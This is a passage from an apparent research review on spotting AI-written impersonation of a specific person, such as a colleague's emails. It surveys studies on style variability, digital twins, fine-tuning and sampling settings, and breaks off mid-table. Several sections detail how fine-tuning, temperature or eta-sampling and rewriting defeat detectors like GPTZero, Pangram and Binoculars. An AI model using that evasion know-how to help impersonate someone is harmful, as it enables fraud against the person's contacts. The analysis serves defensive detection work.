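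In the much larger collection that Zanotto and Aroyehun used, people varied more than chat models on linguistic features but not on style embeddings. Text length may explain the difference. It is one of the ten linguistic features and runs into the hundreds of words, while most of the others are single digits or fractions. They describe adding up squared differences and don't mention any rescaling, and their figures for human variability in each genre also run into the hundreds, so length probably dominates the comparison on linguistic features.

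The reported standard errors imply that the lengths of human texts had a standard deviation of about 320 words, compared with about 94 for GPT-4's. Human poems and book passages vary widely in length, while a chatbot asked for one tends to produce a similar length each time. An impostor could remove this difference by asking the chatbot for a three-line email.

### Different targets, one model's habits

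There is better evidence that one model's imitations of different people resemble each other. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to write Amazon reviews in the style of particular reviewers, hoping to make the models' output as varied as possible. A style embedding trained only on human writing could still pick out the machine texts. Given a handful of examples from one model, it could also find other texts by that model.

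Imitations by the newer models can also be detected. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to identify which of the six models, or a human, had written a review, and tested it on imitations of people it hadn't been trained on. It was right 87% of the time. It correctly identified more than 95% of the human reviews but less than 74% of Gemini's, and it most often mislabelled the ones it missed as human.

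Some of those traces may be trivial, such as apostrophe style, which an impostor can fix with one search and replace. Among the twenty words and phrases that helped the classifier most, "I've", "don't" and "you're" each appear twice, probably because some texts had straight apostrophes and others had curly ones, and the classifier counted the two versions as different words. A classifier using LUAR embeddings was just as accurate and may have picked up the same difference.

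Different models may also share habits. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), most of the detectors' misattributions reflected a real similarity in style between the two writers.

How much of the targets' individuality survives in imitations depends on which words the researchers count. *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts* (Pawłowski and Walkowiak, 2026) used 744 passages from novels by 22 French-language authors. Five models summarised each passage in 500 words and then wrote a new story from the summary in the author's style. A simple classifier predicted each text's author from the five texts most similar to it.

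| Most frequent words counted | Correct author, human texts | Correct author, imitations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 89% | 86% |

The imitations were mostly hard to tell apart by the 100 most frequent words, which are largely grammatical ones such as "de" and "que", although 29% accuracy is still far better than the 5% or so expected from guessing. With 5,000 words, the imitations were nearly as easy to tell apart as the originals. But a list that long includes many words about the plot, and all five models had written versions of the same passages. Unless Pawłowski and Walkowiak kept those versions apart, the classifier could identify the right author by matching a text to another model's version of the same scene.

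In the experiment with Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, a classifier trained on short strings of characters from their novels recognised 97% of unseen passages by them but only 66% of the imitations. Guessing would give 33%. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* reports that the rate for imitations ranged from 56% for GPT-4o to 76% for Mistral Large. Some of the drop from 97% must come from the subject, since every imitation was about a bus journey and the novels were not.

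These results suggest that a monitor should compare emails across senders. If emails from Dan, from the finance director and from a customer in Leeds all start using the same constructions in the same week, one model may be writing for all three, though the company's new writing assistant could also be the cause. Similarity across senders is weak evidence about whether the emails signed by Dan are too similar to each other.

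### Imitations that scatter more than the original

Pawłowski and Walkowiak come closest to making this comparison, and their result goes against the hypothesis that imitations resemble each other more. For each text, they measured the distance to the most similar other text by the same author or, for imitations, by the same model imitating the same author. Using the 1,000 most frequent words, the average distance was 0.419 for the real authors, while the averages for the imitations ranged from 0.451 for GPT-4o mini to 0.549 for DeepSeek-V3. The real authors also had the lowest average with 500, 3,000 and 5,000 words.

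So an author's own passages had closer neighbours than the imitations of that author did. But the distance to the nearest neighbour doesn't measure how spread out the whole set is. For example, four texts at positions 0, 1, 50 and 51 on a line have closer neighbours than four at 0, 10, 20 and 30 (1 apart compared with 10), but are more spread out.

Real novelists probably look like the first set. The collection has about ten passages per novel and three or four novels per author. A passage's nearest neighbour will usually come from the same book and share its characters, places and narrator. An author could therefore write three very different novels and still have a low score.

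Several other features of the study make the imitations look more scattered. The models often fell short of the requested 2,560 words, and shorter texts have noisier word frequencies. Some requests failed, so each model produced fewer texts than the humans had, which made near neighbours scarcer. When a story was too short, the researchers asked for a longer version, and these second attempts formed a separate cluster in their plot of the whole collection. The researchers traced the cluster to their follow-up prompt after first looking for an explanation in the authors' gender, genre and continent.

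Pawłowski and Walkowiak say that their results don't strongly confirm or refute their hypotheses. Still, the finding doesn't fit the assumption that imitations always cluster more tightly than the real person's texts, so it would be risky for a monitor to rely on that assumption.

### Digital twins

Survey researchers have studied a different sort of imitation called a digital twin, a model that answers questions as a specific person, usually after reading that person's answers to other questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, politics and money. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins.

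The twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140. Although the model was given 500 answers about each person, the twins' answers were closer on average to those of the same model with no personal information (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people's (0.252 away). The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, and it never rose above about 0.23 when Peng and colleagues tried other temperatures, newer models and a version fine-tuned on the survey data.

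*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same pattern in a survey about trust in health care. The twins' answers bunched around the middle of the scale and had smaller standard deviations than the human answers.

This is strong evidence of low variation between different people's twins. For each question, the researchers compared the spread of answers from a group of humans with the spread from their twins. A low figure means that the model made Dan and the finance director too similar, but it doesn't show whether Dan's twin would answer too consistently if someone asked it again.

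Low variation is also what a good forecaster would produce. Any answer consists of a part that the available information can predict and a part that it can't:

- variance of real answers = variance of the best possible predictions + variance of the unpredictable rest

Unless a forecaster knows everything, its best predictions vary less than the real answers. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, their variance would be 0.2², or 4%, of the variance of the human answers. A twin that gives its best guess each time is therefore forecasting sensibly, but its answers vary too little to impersonate a person well.

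A model writing as Dan might vary too little from email to email for the same reason. If it always writes the email Dan would be most likely to send, it leaves out his less predictable ones, such as a limerick in reply to a budget query. Whether models do this with real people's emails is still an open question, because survey answers are single numbers, unlike emails.

Peng and colleagues cite earlier survey work in which digital twins matched people's answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers. People therefore matched their own answers about 82% of the time. Asking each twin the same questions twice would show whether it is more consistent than that, and would cost little.

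### The missing experiment

The data from the Amazon experiment may already contain part of the answer. Each model wrote two imitations of each person with the simple prompt. Two texts are too few to estimate one person's variance well, but the estimates can be averaged across the 100 people. Each model's imitations would provide 100 independent differences, and the six real reviews per person would provide 500. For a simple measure such as mean sentence length, the standard error of the log variance ratio would be about √(2/100 + 2/500), or 0.155. That is enough to detect a 1.5-fold difference in variance 80% of the time with a 5% false positive rate.

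These reviewers vary unusually little, so it would be impressive if the imitations varied even less, but if they varied more, that might only reflect how the researchers picked the reviewers to imitate.

A proper experiment would start with ordinary people and go roughly like this:

1. Choose 100 people at random, each with at least 60 emails from before chatbots were common.
2. For each person, give the model 30 of the emails as examples and hold back the other 30.
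3. Describe the occasion of each held-back email in neutral terms, covering who it is to, what it has to say and roughly how long it should be.
4. Have the model write an email as that person for each occasion, starting a new conversation every time.
5. Cut each real email and its imitation to the same length, and check the imitations for copied sentences.
6. For each person, divide the variance of the real emails by the variance of the imitations on several measures, such as sentence length, lexical diversity, surprisal and distance in a style embedding.

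Matching the occasions is the most important step, since much of the variety in Dan's writing comes from them. The notes would need to avoid quoting Dan's phrasing, which would give the model some of that variety.

The researchers should also compare each person's real emails with other real emails by the same person. Any difference between these comes from chance or from changes in the person's circumstances, so the comparison gives the false positive rate. A second set of imitations, all written for one occasion, would show how much of the model's variety comes from writing for different occasions.

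With 30 emails on each side for each of 100 people, the study could detect an average difference in variance as small as about 10%, assuming roughly bell-shaped data. For one person, it could reliably detect only a variance difference of about 2.5 times or more. Researchers could therefore show with little doubt that models vary less on average than the people they imitate, but Dan's monitor might still be unable to use that finding. They should publish the variance ratio for each person, because the average alone wouldn't show how many people a variance test could protect.

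## Do the signs fade when the model knows the person or is trained on their writing?

An impostor who has broken into Dan's account can give a model years of his emails instead of a few samples, or train the model on them. More material generally makes imitations more convincing, and training on a person's texts has nearly removed the traces that AI-text detectors rely on. Such training may also make the imitations vary as much as the person's own writing does, but the experiments mostly measured resemblance, not variability.

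### Five samples of everyday writing

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on 400 ordinary writers: journalists, Enron employees, Reddit users and bloggers. GPT-4.1 summarised each of about 40,000 genuine texts. The model under test then wrote its own version from the summary and five other randomly chosen texts by the same person. A verifier compared the model's version with the genuine text, and the commercial detector GPTZero judged whether a human had written the model's version. Some models also wrote from the summary alone.

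| Genre | Accepted as the author's, no samples | Accepted as the author's, five samples | Passed as human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93% to 94% | 95% to 97% | 0% to 31% |
| Email | 85% to 86% | 96% to 97% | 14% to 54% |
| Reddit | 49% to 57% | 50% to 66% | 0% to 21% |
| Blogs | 8% to 10% | 17% to 21% | 0% to 19% |

The ranges cover the different models. In the email test, the verifier accepted about 85% of the emails from models that had never seen the person's writing, and samples of that writing raised the rate by only about 11 percentage points. Most of the imitations apparently passed because each had the same content as the genuine email beside it. In Zeng and Nini's experiment, where GPT-4o rewrote another person's text, most of the evidence was against the imitations being genuine.

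The samples made more difference to GPTZero's results. Without them, no more than 5% of any model's imitations passed as human in any genre. With them, GPTZero detected between 46% and 86% of the email imitations, depending on the model, while wrongly flagging 0.8% of the genuine emails.

Giving the models ten samples instead of two changed little. The choice of samples mattered more, but its effects were inconsistent. Samples of about the same length as the target text raised the share of Reddit imitations that passed as human from 11% to 52%, but lowered it for emails from 37% to 24%. Samples on the same topic cut the verifier's acceptance of emails from 95% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such samples show too little of the person's range. That can't be the whole explanation, because the verifier accepted slightly more than 81% of emails from models given no samples.

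One of their other measures comes closer to variability. They built a profile of each person's style from many features and computed the Mahalanobis distance from each text to the profile. For a single feature, this is:

- distance = |the text's value − the person's average| / the person's standard deviation

Genuine texts had the lowest distances, followed by imitations based on five samples and then those based on none. So the imitations didn't gather so tightly around the person's average that they scored better than genuine texts, which is what a bland but accurate imitation would do. (The comparison may favour the genuine texts, since the description of the profiles suggests that they included those texts.)

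But imitations can be too far from the person's average and too uniform at the same time. For any set of texts, the average squared distance is:

- (offset² + variance of the set) / variance of the person's own texts

Here the offset is the gap between the two averages. Dan's sentence lengths average 13 words with a variance of 42.5, so his own emails score 1. Imitations that average 22 words with a variance of 2.5 score (81 + 2.5)/42.5, or about 2. The imitations are further from Dan's profile than his own emails are, even though their variance is only a seventeenth of his.

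The researchers have published their data and code, which may be enough to test whether imitations vary less than the real person's texts. The data pair every imitation with a genuine text for the same occasion, with an average of 26 pairs for each of the 150 Enron employees. With that many emails, a study could detect an average difference in variance of less than 10%, again assuming roughly bell-shaped data. However, all the models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all the random variation in their answers and might partly explain any lack of variation in the imitations.

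### Years of messages

A long message history can teach a model what someone knows as well as how they write. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people from their private messages, some going back 11 years. The judges were 114 people who knew the targets, from acquaintances to close family. Most were computer science students in their early twenties. They had three-minute text chats with either the real person or a model. After each chat, they guessed which it was and then learned the answer.

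| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

All the models in the table could also look up facts about the person's life in a summary of the messages. The prompts included one short chat as a sample of style. Fine-tuning a small open model on 500 examples worked as well as prompting the best commercial model, and cost less than $5.

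The judges also took the real person for a machine 29% of the time, compared with 56% for the best imitation, so a friend's verdict of "AI" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9 in favour of an impersonation. People who often texted the target judged better, but being close to the target made no significant difference, so a colleague who messages Dan every day may be a better judge than a sister who never texts him.

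Some questions reliably exposed the models, such as where the person was or what they thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show. A model with web access could now answer the question about the show, but it still wouldn't have access to Dan's location.

Shi and colleagues didn't measure variability, but the typical faults they describe may reflect it. The prompted models were too polished and constantly enthusiastic, which looks like too little variation. The fine-tuned models sometimes changed topic or opinion mid-conversation, which looks like too much.

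*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct complaints about repetition. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning, to imitate the lead author. His archive held 434,085 messages from about ten years, and he had written 39% of them. Before each reply, the system retrieved the 50 most relevant stretches of old conversation. It also had his autobiography, personality-test scores and notes on his style.

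Twenty of his friends each chatted with him and the system at the same time for up to ten minutes, believing that both were human, and then chose the one they thought was really him. They picked the system in 7 of 20 rounds. An indistinguishable imitation would be picked in about 10, and the sample is too small to rule that out, since the 95% interval runs from 18% to 57%. In a separate set of rounds, the system competed against a friend who was imitating him and was picked in 7 of 10, which is also compatible with chance.

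The friends said they often recognized the system because it overdid a real habit. One complained that it overused emojis, and another had repeatedly seen the same two emojis in a row. A third noticed that "Yo bruh" had appeared three times in the same format. A fourth said that the system used "let's gooooo" too early, whereas the author usually saved it for the end of a conversation. Jamie Starbuck likewise overdid his wife's use of semicolons when he impersonated her.

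This supports the hypothesis, but the only evidence is the reasons the friends gave in interviews after the game. Wellyanto and colleagues didn't count how often the real author repeats himself, and he may do it a lot, as the people in Zeng and Nini's experiment did. The system also repeated itself even though its prompt told it not to repeat messages.

The system did vary too little in its timing, taking about 25 seconds to reply almost every time. People had a similar median, 26 seconds, but averaged 35 because they sometimes paused for much longer. Six of the friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, but none mentioned the timing. Software could easily detect such regular delays, unless the impostor randomised them, which would also be easy.

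*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does report a measure of variety. The study used a small open model and a volunteer's ten-year message archive to answer 60 questions as the volunteer, in five different ways. Seven acquaintances ranked the real answers first more often than any system's answers. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations to the real answers. So an attacker impersonating Dan would fool a new supplier more easily than Dan's own team.

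The share of two-word sequences that were distinct, a measure of variety, was 0.64 for both systems that only retrieved material from the archive, 0.72 for fine-tuning alone, and 0.77 and 0.79 for the two systems that combined fine-tuning with retrieval. Differences in answer length could explain this whole pattern, so the scores don't establish that fine-tuning restores variety.

The lengths can be estimated from two other scores. Precision divides the words an imitation shares with the real answer by the length of the imitation. Recall divides the same shared words by the length of the real answer. Therefore:

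- recall / precision ≈ length of the imitation / length of the real answer

This comes to about 3 for the retrieval systems, 1.4 for fine-tuning alone and 1 for the combined systems. Shorter answers score higher for variety, as they do with the type-token ratio. *Individual Turing Test* gives no score for the volunteer's own answers, so we can't tell whether 0.64 is too low or 0.79 too high.

### Writers the model already knows

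Some people have written so much online that a model can imitate them without being given samples of their writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the subreddit (a forum on one topic). They then gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it. The table shows how many accounts the model identified from at least one of the two imitations.

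| | Opus 5.5 could identify the account from real comments | It could not |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 rated the account as familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| It rated the account as unfamiliar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

One success out of two was enough to count toward the 45%, so Opus 5.5 named the target of between 22% and 45% of the individual comments in that group. This is still remarkable, because it had no list of candidates to choose from.

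The main weakness is that the same model wrote the imitations and judged them. Suppose Opus 5.5 associates a certain user with semicolons and complaints about compilers. It could write a comment full of both and then attribute the comment to that user, even if the real user rarely complains about compilers. For the 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 also identified from real comments, the association can't be entirely wrong, but it could be grossly exaggerated. Opus 5.5 could also recognise the target from a favourite topic, even if the style didn't match. No human or other model judged the imitations, so the experiment shows that Opus 5.5 can recognise its own version of a person, but it's weaker evidence that the imitations would fool the person's friends.

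Desai and colleagues don't report how similar the two imitations of each account were. A high success rate wouldn't count against the hypothesis, because a model that repeated the same caricature of each person would also score well.

If Dan writes only internal emails, he is probably like the 149 accounts that Opus 5.5 neither knew nor could identify, and an impostor would need samples of his writing. The company's founder, who has posted about databases every day since 2012, is less protected.

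### Training on an author's complete works

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote the human imitations. Three chatbots received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and the content to cover in a passage of up to 450 words. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete books.

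The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of imitations, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups also saw the author's original passage.

| Readers and question | Chose the AI version, prompted | Chose the AI version, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
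| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

(The percentages for prompted models are conversions from the odds ratios in the paper, which are easy to misread. The ratio for experts judging the style of fine-tuned models is 8.16, but this doesn't mean that they chose the AI version eight times as often. It divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human, so a 74% win rate gives (0.74/0.26)², or about 8. The AI version won slightly less than three times as often as the human one.)

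Fine-tuning therefore turned the AI's clear loss among experts into a clear win. But readers only judged which of two imitations was closer to the writing of an author such as Atwood or Rushdie, so the winner could still have been easy to tell from the author's own work.

The effect on AI-text detection was even larger. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged any of the human excerpts. With only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, Pangram's true detection rate for them could be as high as about 17%, still far below 97%. Before testing, Chakrabarty and colleagues generated a new excerpt if the model had copied a passage or left out part of the content, and had an ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing, but an impostor could take the same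 steps.

Part of the change may have been fewer clichés, which would suggest less mode collapse. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between the prompted excerpts' detector scores and the experts' dislike of them. After fine-tuning, it accounted for about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero. However, nearly all the fine-tuned excerpts got very low detector scores, so there was little of a link left for clichés or anything else to explain.

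These results don't measure variability. Pangram and GPTZero may rely on other features, so an excerpt that evades them may still vary less in surprisal than the author's writing. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one excerpt, so we can't tell from the data how much a model's imitations differ from one another.

### Would training restore a person's variety?

In theory, the signs should fade when a model is trained on the person's writing. Fine-tuning on someone's emails normally uses the same loss as pretraining, so a perfectly fine-tuned model would vary as much as that person does. This is the main reason to doubt that low variability could expose an impostor who has trained a model on the target's emails.

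A few hundred emails probably can't make a model that accurate, but imperfect training wouldn't necessarily make it too uniform. Suppose 90% of a model's emails match Dan's own, with an average sentence length of 13 words and a variance of 42.5. The other 10% are typical assistant's emails, with an average of 20 and a variance of 4. The variance of the whole set is:

- 0.9 × 42.5 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (20 − 13)² ≈ 43.1

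That is slightly more than Dan's own variance, so a variance test would find nothing wrong, even though one email in ten sounds nothing like him. A verifier that scored each email separately would be more likely to detect the problem. The sudden changes of topic in Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models also suggest that training can produce too much variation in some respects.

It's also uncertain how well the results for novelists apply to Dan. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relationship between how much text an author had written and how well the imitation succeeded, but even an author with only two books has written far more than a few hundred short emails. The results from private messages suggest that a small archive can still help, since 500 examples were enough for a small model to match the best prompted chatbot.

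Generating enough text to test variability directly would cost around $12 at the price Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models would write 30 excerpts of 450 words instead of one, for a total of about 400,000 words. Researchers could then compare each model's excerpts with 30 passages by the author it imitates, all kept out of the training data, using the same content descriptions for both.

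## Do the signs survive other sampling settings and deliberate rewriting?

An impostor can change how a model's output varies without training the model. Anyone running an open model can adjust how it samples each word, and any chatbot user can ask for several drafts or have a draft rewritten. These changes easily disturb the signs that depend on surprisal. Style embeddings are much more robust, although they can also fail on a single text. Nobody seems to have tested how these changes affect the variation between one person's emails.

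### Five ways to say that a server is down

Suppose a model writing as Dan has produced "The staging server is" and has five candidates for the next word, the most likely of which has a probability of 60%. Temperature flattens or sharpens the five probabilities, and top-p keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a set total. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third setting, min-p, which keeps every word that is at least a chosen fraction as likely as the top one. With a min-p of 0.05, the cut-off here is 0.05 × 60%, or 3%.

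| Setting | down | broken | unavailable | stuck | wedged | Entropy (bits) | Variance of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 23% | 18% | 13% | 7% | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.83 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 61% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 0 | 1.52 | 1.19 |

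Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when one word is certain and 2.32 when all five are equally likely. The last column assumes the monitor scores each word with the unchanged probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the variance of surprisal almost five times as large, so an impostor can change this sign greatly by adjusting one setting.

But Dan says "wedged". Suppose he uses it 80% of the time and each of the four other words 5% of the time. His entropy is then 1.12 bits, which is lower than the unchanged model's. A temperature of about 0.66 would give the model the same entropy as Dan, but it would then write "wedged" only 0.4% of the time. Raising the temperature would increase that share a little, but never beyond 20%, because temperature can't change which word is most likely. Top-p and min-p remove "wedged" completely.

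The model could learn to prefer "wedged" from examples of Dan's emails. Changing the sampling settings can't create that preference, because the settings apply the same rule to every person's favourite words.

### Where the extra randomness goes

Real models choose from many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose the five words share 99.9% of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, each unsuitable token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined share rises to 78%.

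A top-p of 0.9 would barely help, since it would have to keep about 44,000 of the unsuitable tokens to reach 90%. A min-p of 0.05 would remove them all and keep the five words. Nguyen and colleagues' maths results support this argument for min-p. With the open model Mistral 7B at a temperature of 1.5, accuracy on grade-school problems was 18% with min-p and under 1% with top-p. Both had reached about 35% at a temperature of 0.7, so min-p reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it.

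It is less clear that min-p gives a better mix of quality and variety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the human ratings behind that claim and found that the original analysis had left out a third of them. They compared min-p with two other methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures. After they corrected for multiple tests, only one of the 12 comparisons clearly favoured min-p. In a second human study, min-p's advantages appeared mainly at settings where all the methods scored worse.

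Real models are also messier than my example with its neat gap between five good words and a pile of bad ones.

 

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found that suitable and unsuitable tokens are mixed far down the likelihood ranking, so any cut-off either drops good tokens or lets in bad ones. They tuned several sampling methods to maximise variety in meaning while keeping at least 80% of the texts valid. Top-p and unfiltered sampling each scored 0.25 for variety, min-p 0.29, and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, 0.33. A filter that was given the tokens that led to valid text, and applied only to the first two tokens of each text, scored 0.40. The scores varied a lot between tests, but they suggest that the model had good alternatives that the usual settings couldn't separate from bad ones.

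Banayeeanzade and colleagues count a model as fully diverse when it gives every valid answer equally often. That suits brainstorming, but it is the wrong target for an impersonator, because a person like Dan doesn't use all the acceptable ways to report a broken server equally often.

### Different words, similar ideas

A model can vary its wording and still make the same point every time. *Artificial Hivemind* tested this with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. It reports that 61% of the similarity scores for a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, and 81% exceeded 0.7. At more ordinary settings, 79% exceeded 0.8. Some of that similarity comes from answering the same request, but the extra randomness clearly didn't produce a new idea each time.

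*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* likewise found that changing the sampling or the prompt wasn't enough to restore variety in book reviews and code, possibly because the narrowing happens before the model assigns probabilities. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that the model's internal state gets confined to a small region as it writes, and that changing the rule for picking tokens can't reliably fix this.

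Habits link choices across a whole email or across several weeks. Dan, for example, may open most of his emails with "Quick one", put bad news first and get terser as a deadline approaches. If an impostor starts a new conversation for each email, the random draws in one are independent of those in the next. A higher temperature might make a particular email terse, but it won't make the emails terse specifically in the week before a release.

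### Detectors at 37 settings

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, the study that used Simpson's index, also measured how much sampling settings affect detectors. The researchers took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model, write a counterpart to each at 37 settings. They tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two detectors that need no training examples. Both compare a text's surprisal with the surprisal a language model would expect at each point, so an unusual topic doesn't automatically make a text look human.

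| Text | Lexical diversity (MTLD) | Perplexity | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95 | 14 | | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70 | 11 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Mild repetition penalty | 428 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 103 | 74 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
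| Loosest eta-sampling | 93 | 17 | 0.767 | 0.780 |

(A repetition penalty makes words less likely once the text has used them. Eta-sampling drops tokens below a floor that depends on how uncertain the model is.)

The AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.002 because nearly every machine text was even more surprising than the real human texts, and so scored as more human. The scores still separate the two kinds of text, since reversing them would turn 0.002 into 0.998. The researchers point out that a second threshold, for texts too surprising to be human, would fix the problem for Binoculars.

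At high temperatures, the output also had grammatical errors, drifted into other languages and often made no sense, so an email like that would be unlikely to get anyone's password.

The more worrying results are those closer to 0.5, where the human and machine scores overlap. With the loosest eta-sampling, the texts came close to the human averages for lexical diversity and perplexity, and Binoculars dropped to 0.767. Fast-DetectGPT did worst with the repetition penalty, which left its human and machine scores thoroughly mixed. Both detectors also used the same model that had written the texts, an advantage Dan's monitor wouldn't have because the impostor's model would be unknown.

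A classifier trained on low-temperature texts was right about 95% of the time on similar texts but only 63% of the time on high-temperature ones, where guessing would give 50%. Training it on a mixture of sampling settings brought accuracy to at least 95% at every setting. But accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from other sources. The classifier had apparently learned more about one collection of human writing than about human writing in general.

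Whether text looks "too repetitive" or "too predictable" to Dan's monitor depends partly on the sampling temperature. This model would match the human average for lexical diversity at one temperature between 0.9 and 1, and for perplexity at another. The study didn't involve imitation, and a chatbot's probabilities are usually more lopsided than a base model's, so the same temperatures could have quite different effects on an imitation of Dan.

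### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the request instead of the sampling settings. The user asks the model for several answers, each with an estimated probability, then picks one at random or according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that a model giving its most typical reply will answer "tell me a joke" with the most typical joke, but will answer a request for a range of jokes with a varied set.

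Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as asking directly. Zhang and colleagues also followed one open model, Tulu 3 70B, through its training. After preference training, its poems kept 24% of the base model's variety when requested directly and 67% with verbalized sampling. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs scored 1.83 with direct requests and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, but asking for a list of jokes without probabilities scored 2.93.

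Other researchers found the probabilities to be of limited use. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for a plain list of up to 100 answers, and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 94% compared with 92% for the plain list.

The extra variety can also lower quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested a version that asks for unlikely answers and had another model rate the results. Compared with direct requests, ratings fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues had found smaller losses for more capable models, and some of their more elaborate versions improved quality.

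Their dialogue experiment comes closest to imitation. Each model received a short profile of a real participant and played a person being urged to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the variety of wording and the spread of donations moved closer to the human figures, but the language remained more complex than people's. Like most of the human comparisons so far, the experiment looked at variation across many people. It didn't test whether a model could reproduce one participant's habits over several conversations.

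### The right amount of variety in the wrong places

None of these methods has any built-in knowledge of how Dan varies. A measure from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* helps to show why that matters. For any prompt, the collision probability is the chance that two independent answers match:

- C = Σ p²
- R = C for the model / C for the people it should match

An R of 1 means that the model repeats itself as often as the person it imitates. For Dan's description of the server, C is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.65. At a temperature of 0.66, the model's C is about 0.61, so R is 0.93. By this measure the imitation is nearly perfect, although Dan usually says "wedged" and the model almost never does.

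Fine-tuning on the target's answers can correct both problems, because it teaches the model which answers are common as well as how many there are. Before fine-tuning in the study, three of four small models had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. Afterwards, all four were close to 1. On programming tasks, some models started above 1 and others below, and they moved towards it.

The researchers also proved that the gap between the model's C and the target's can't exceed √KL, where KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target's. This bound is useful for a single survey answer but not for a whole email. If the model's average surprisal per token is 0.01 above the best possible, KL for a 300-token email is 3. The bound is then about 1.7, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

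### Deliberate rewriting

An impostor can also try to remove the signs after the model has written a draft, or use a model tuned to avoid them. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) tested both approaches on Reddit comments. Its detector compares a style embedding of the questioned text with those of 100 known machine texts. Like other AI-text detectors, it doesn't use any writing by the target.

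| Change | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, style-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (models used for tuning) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
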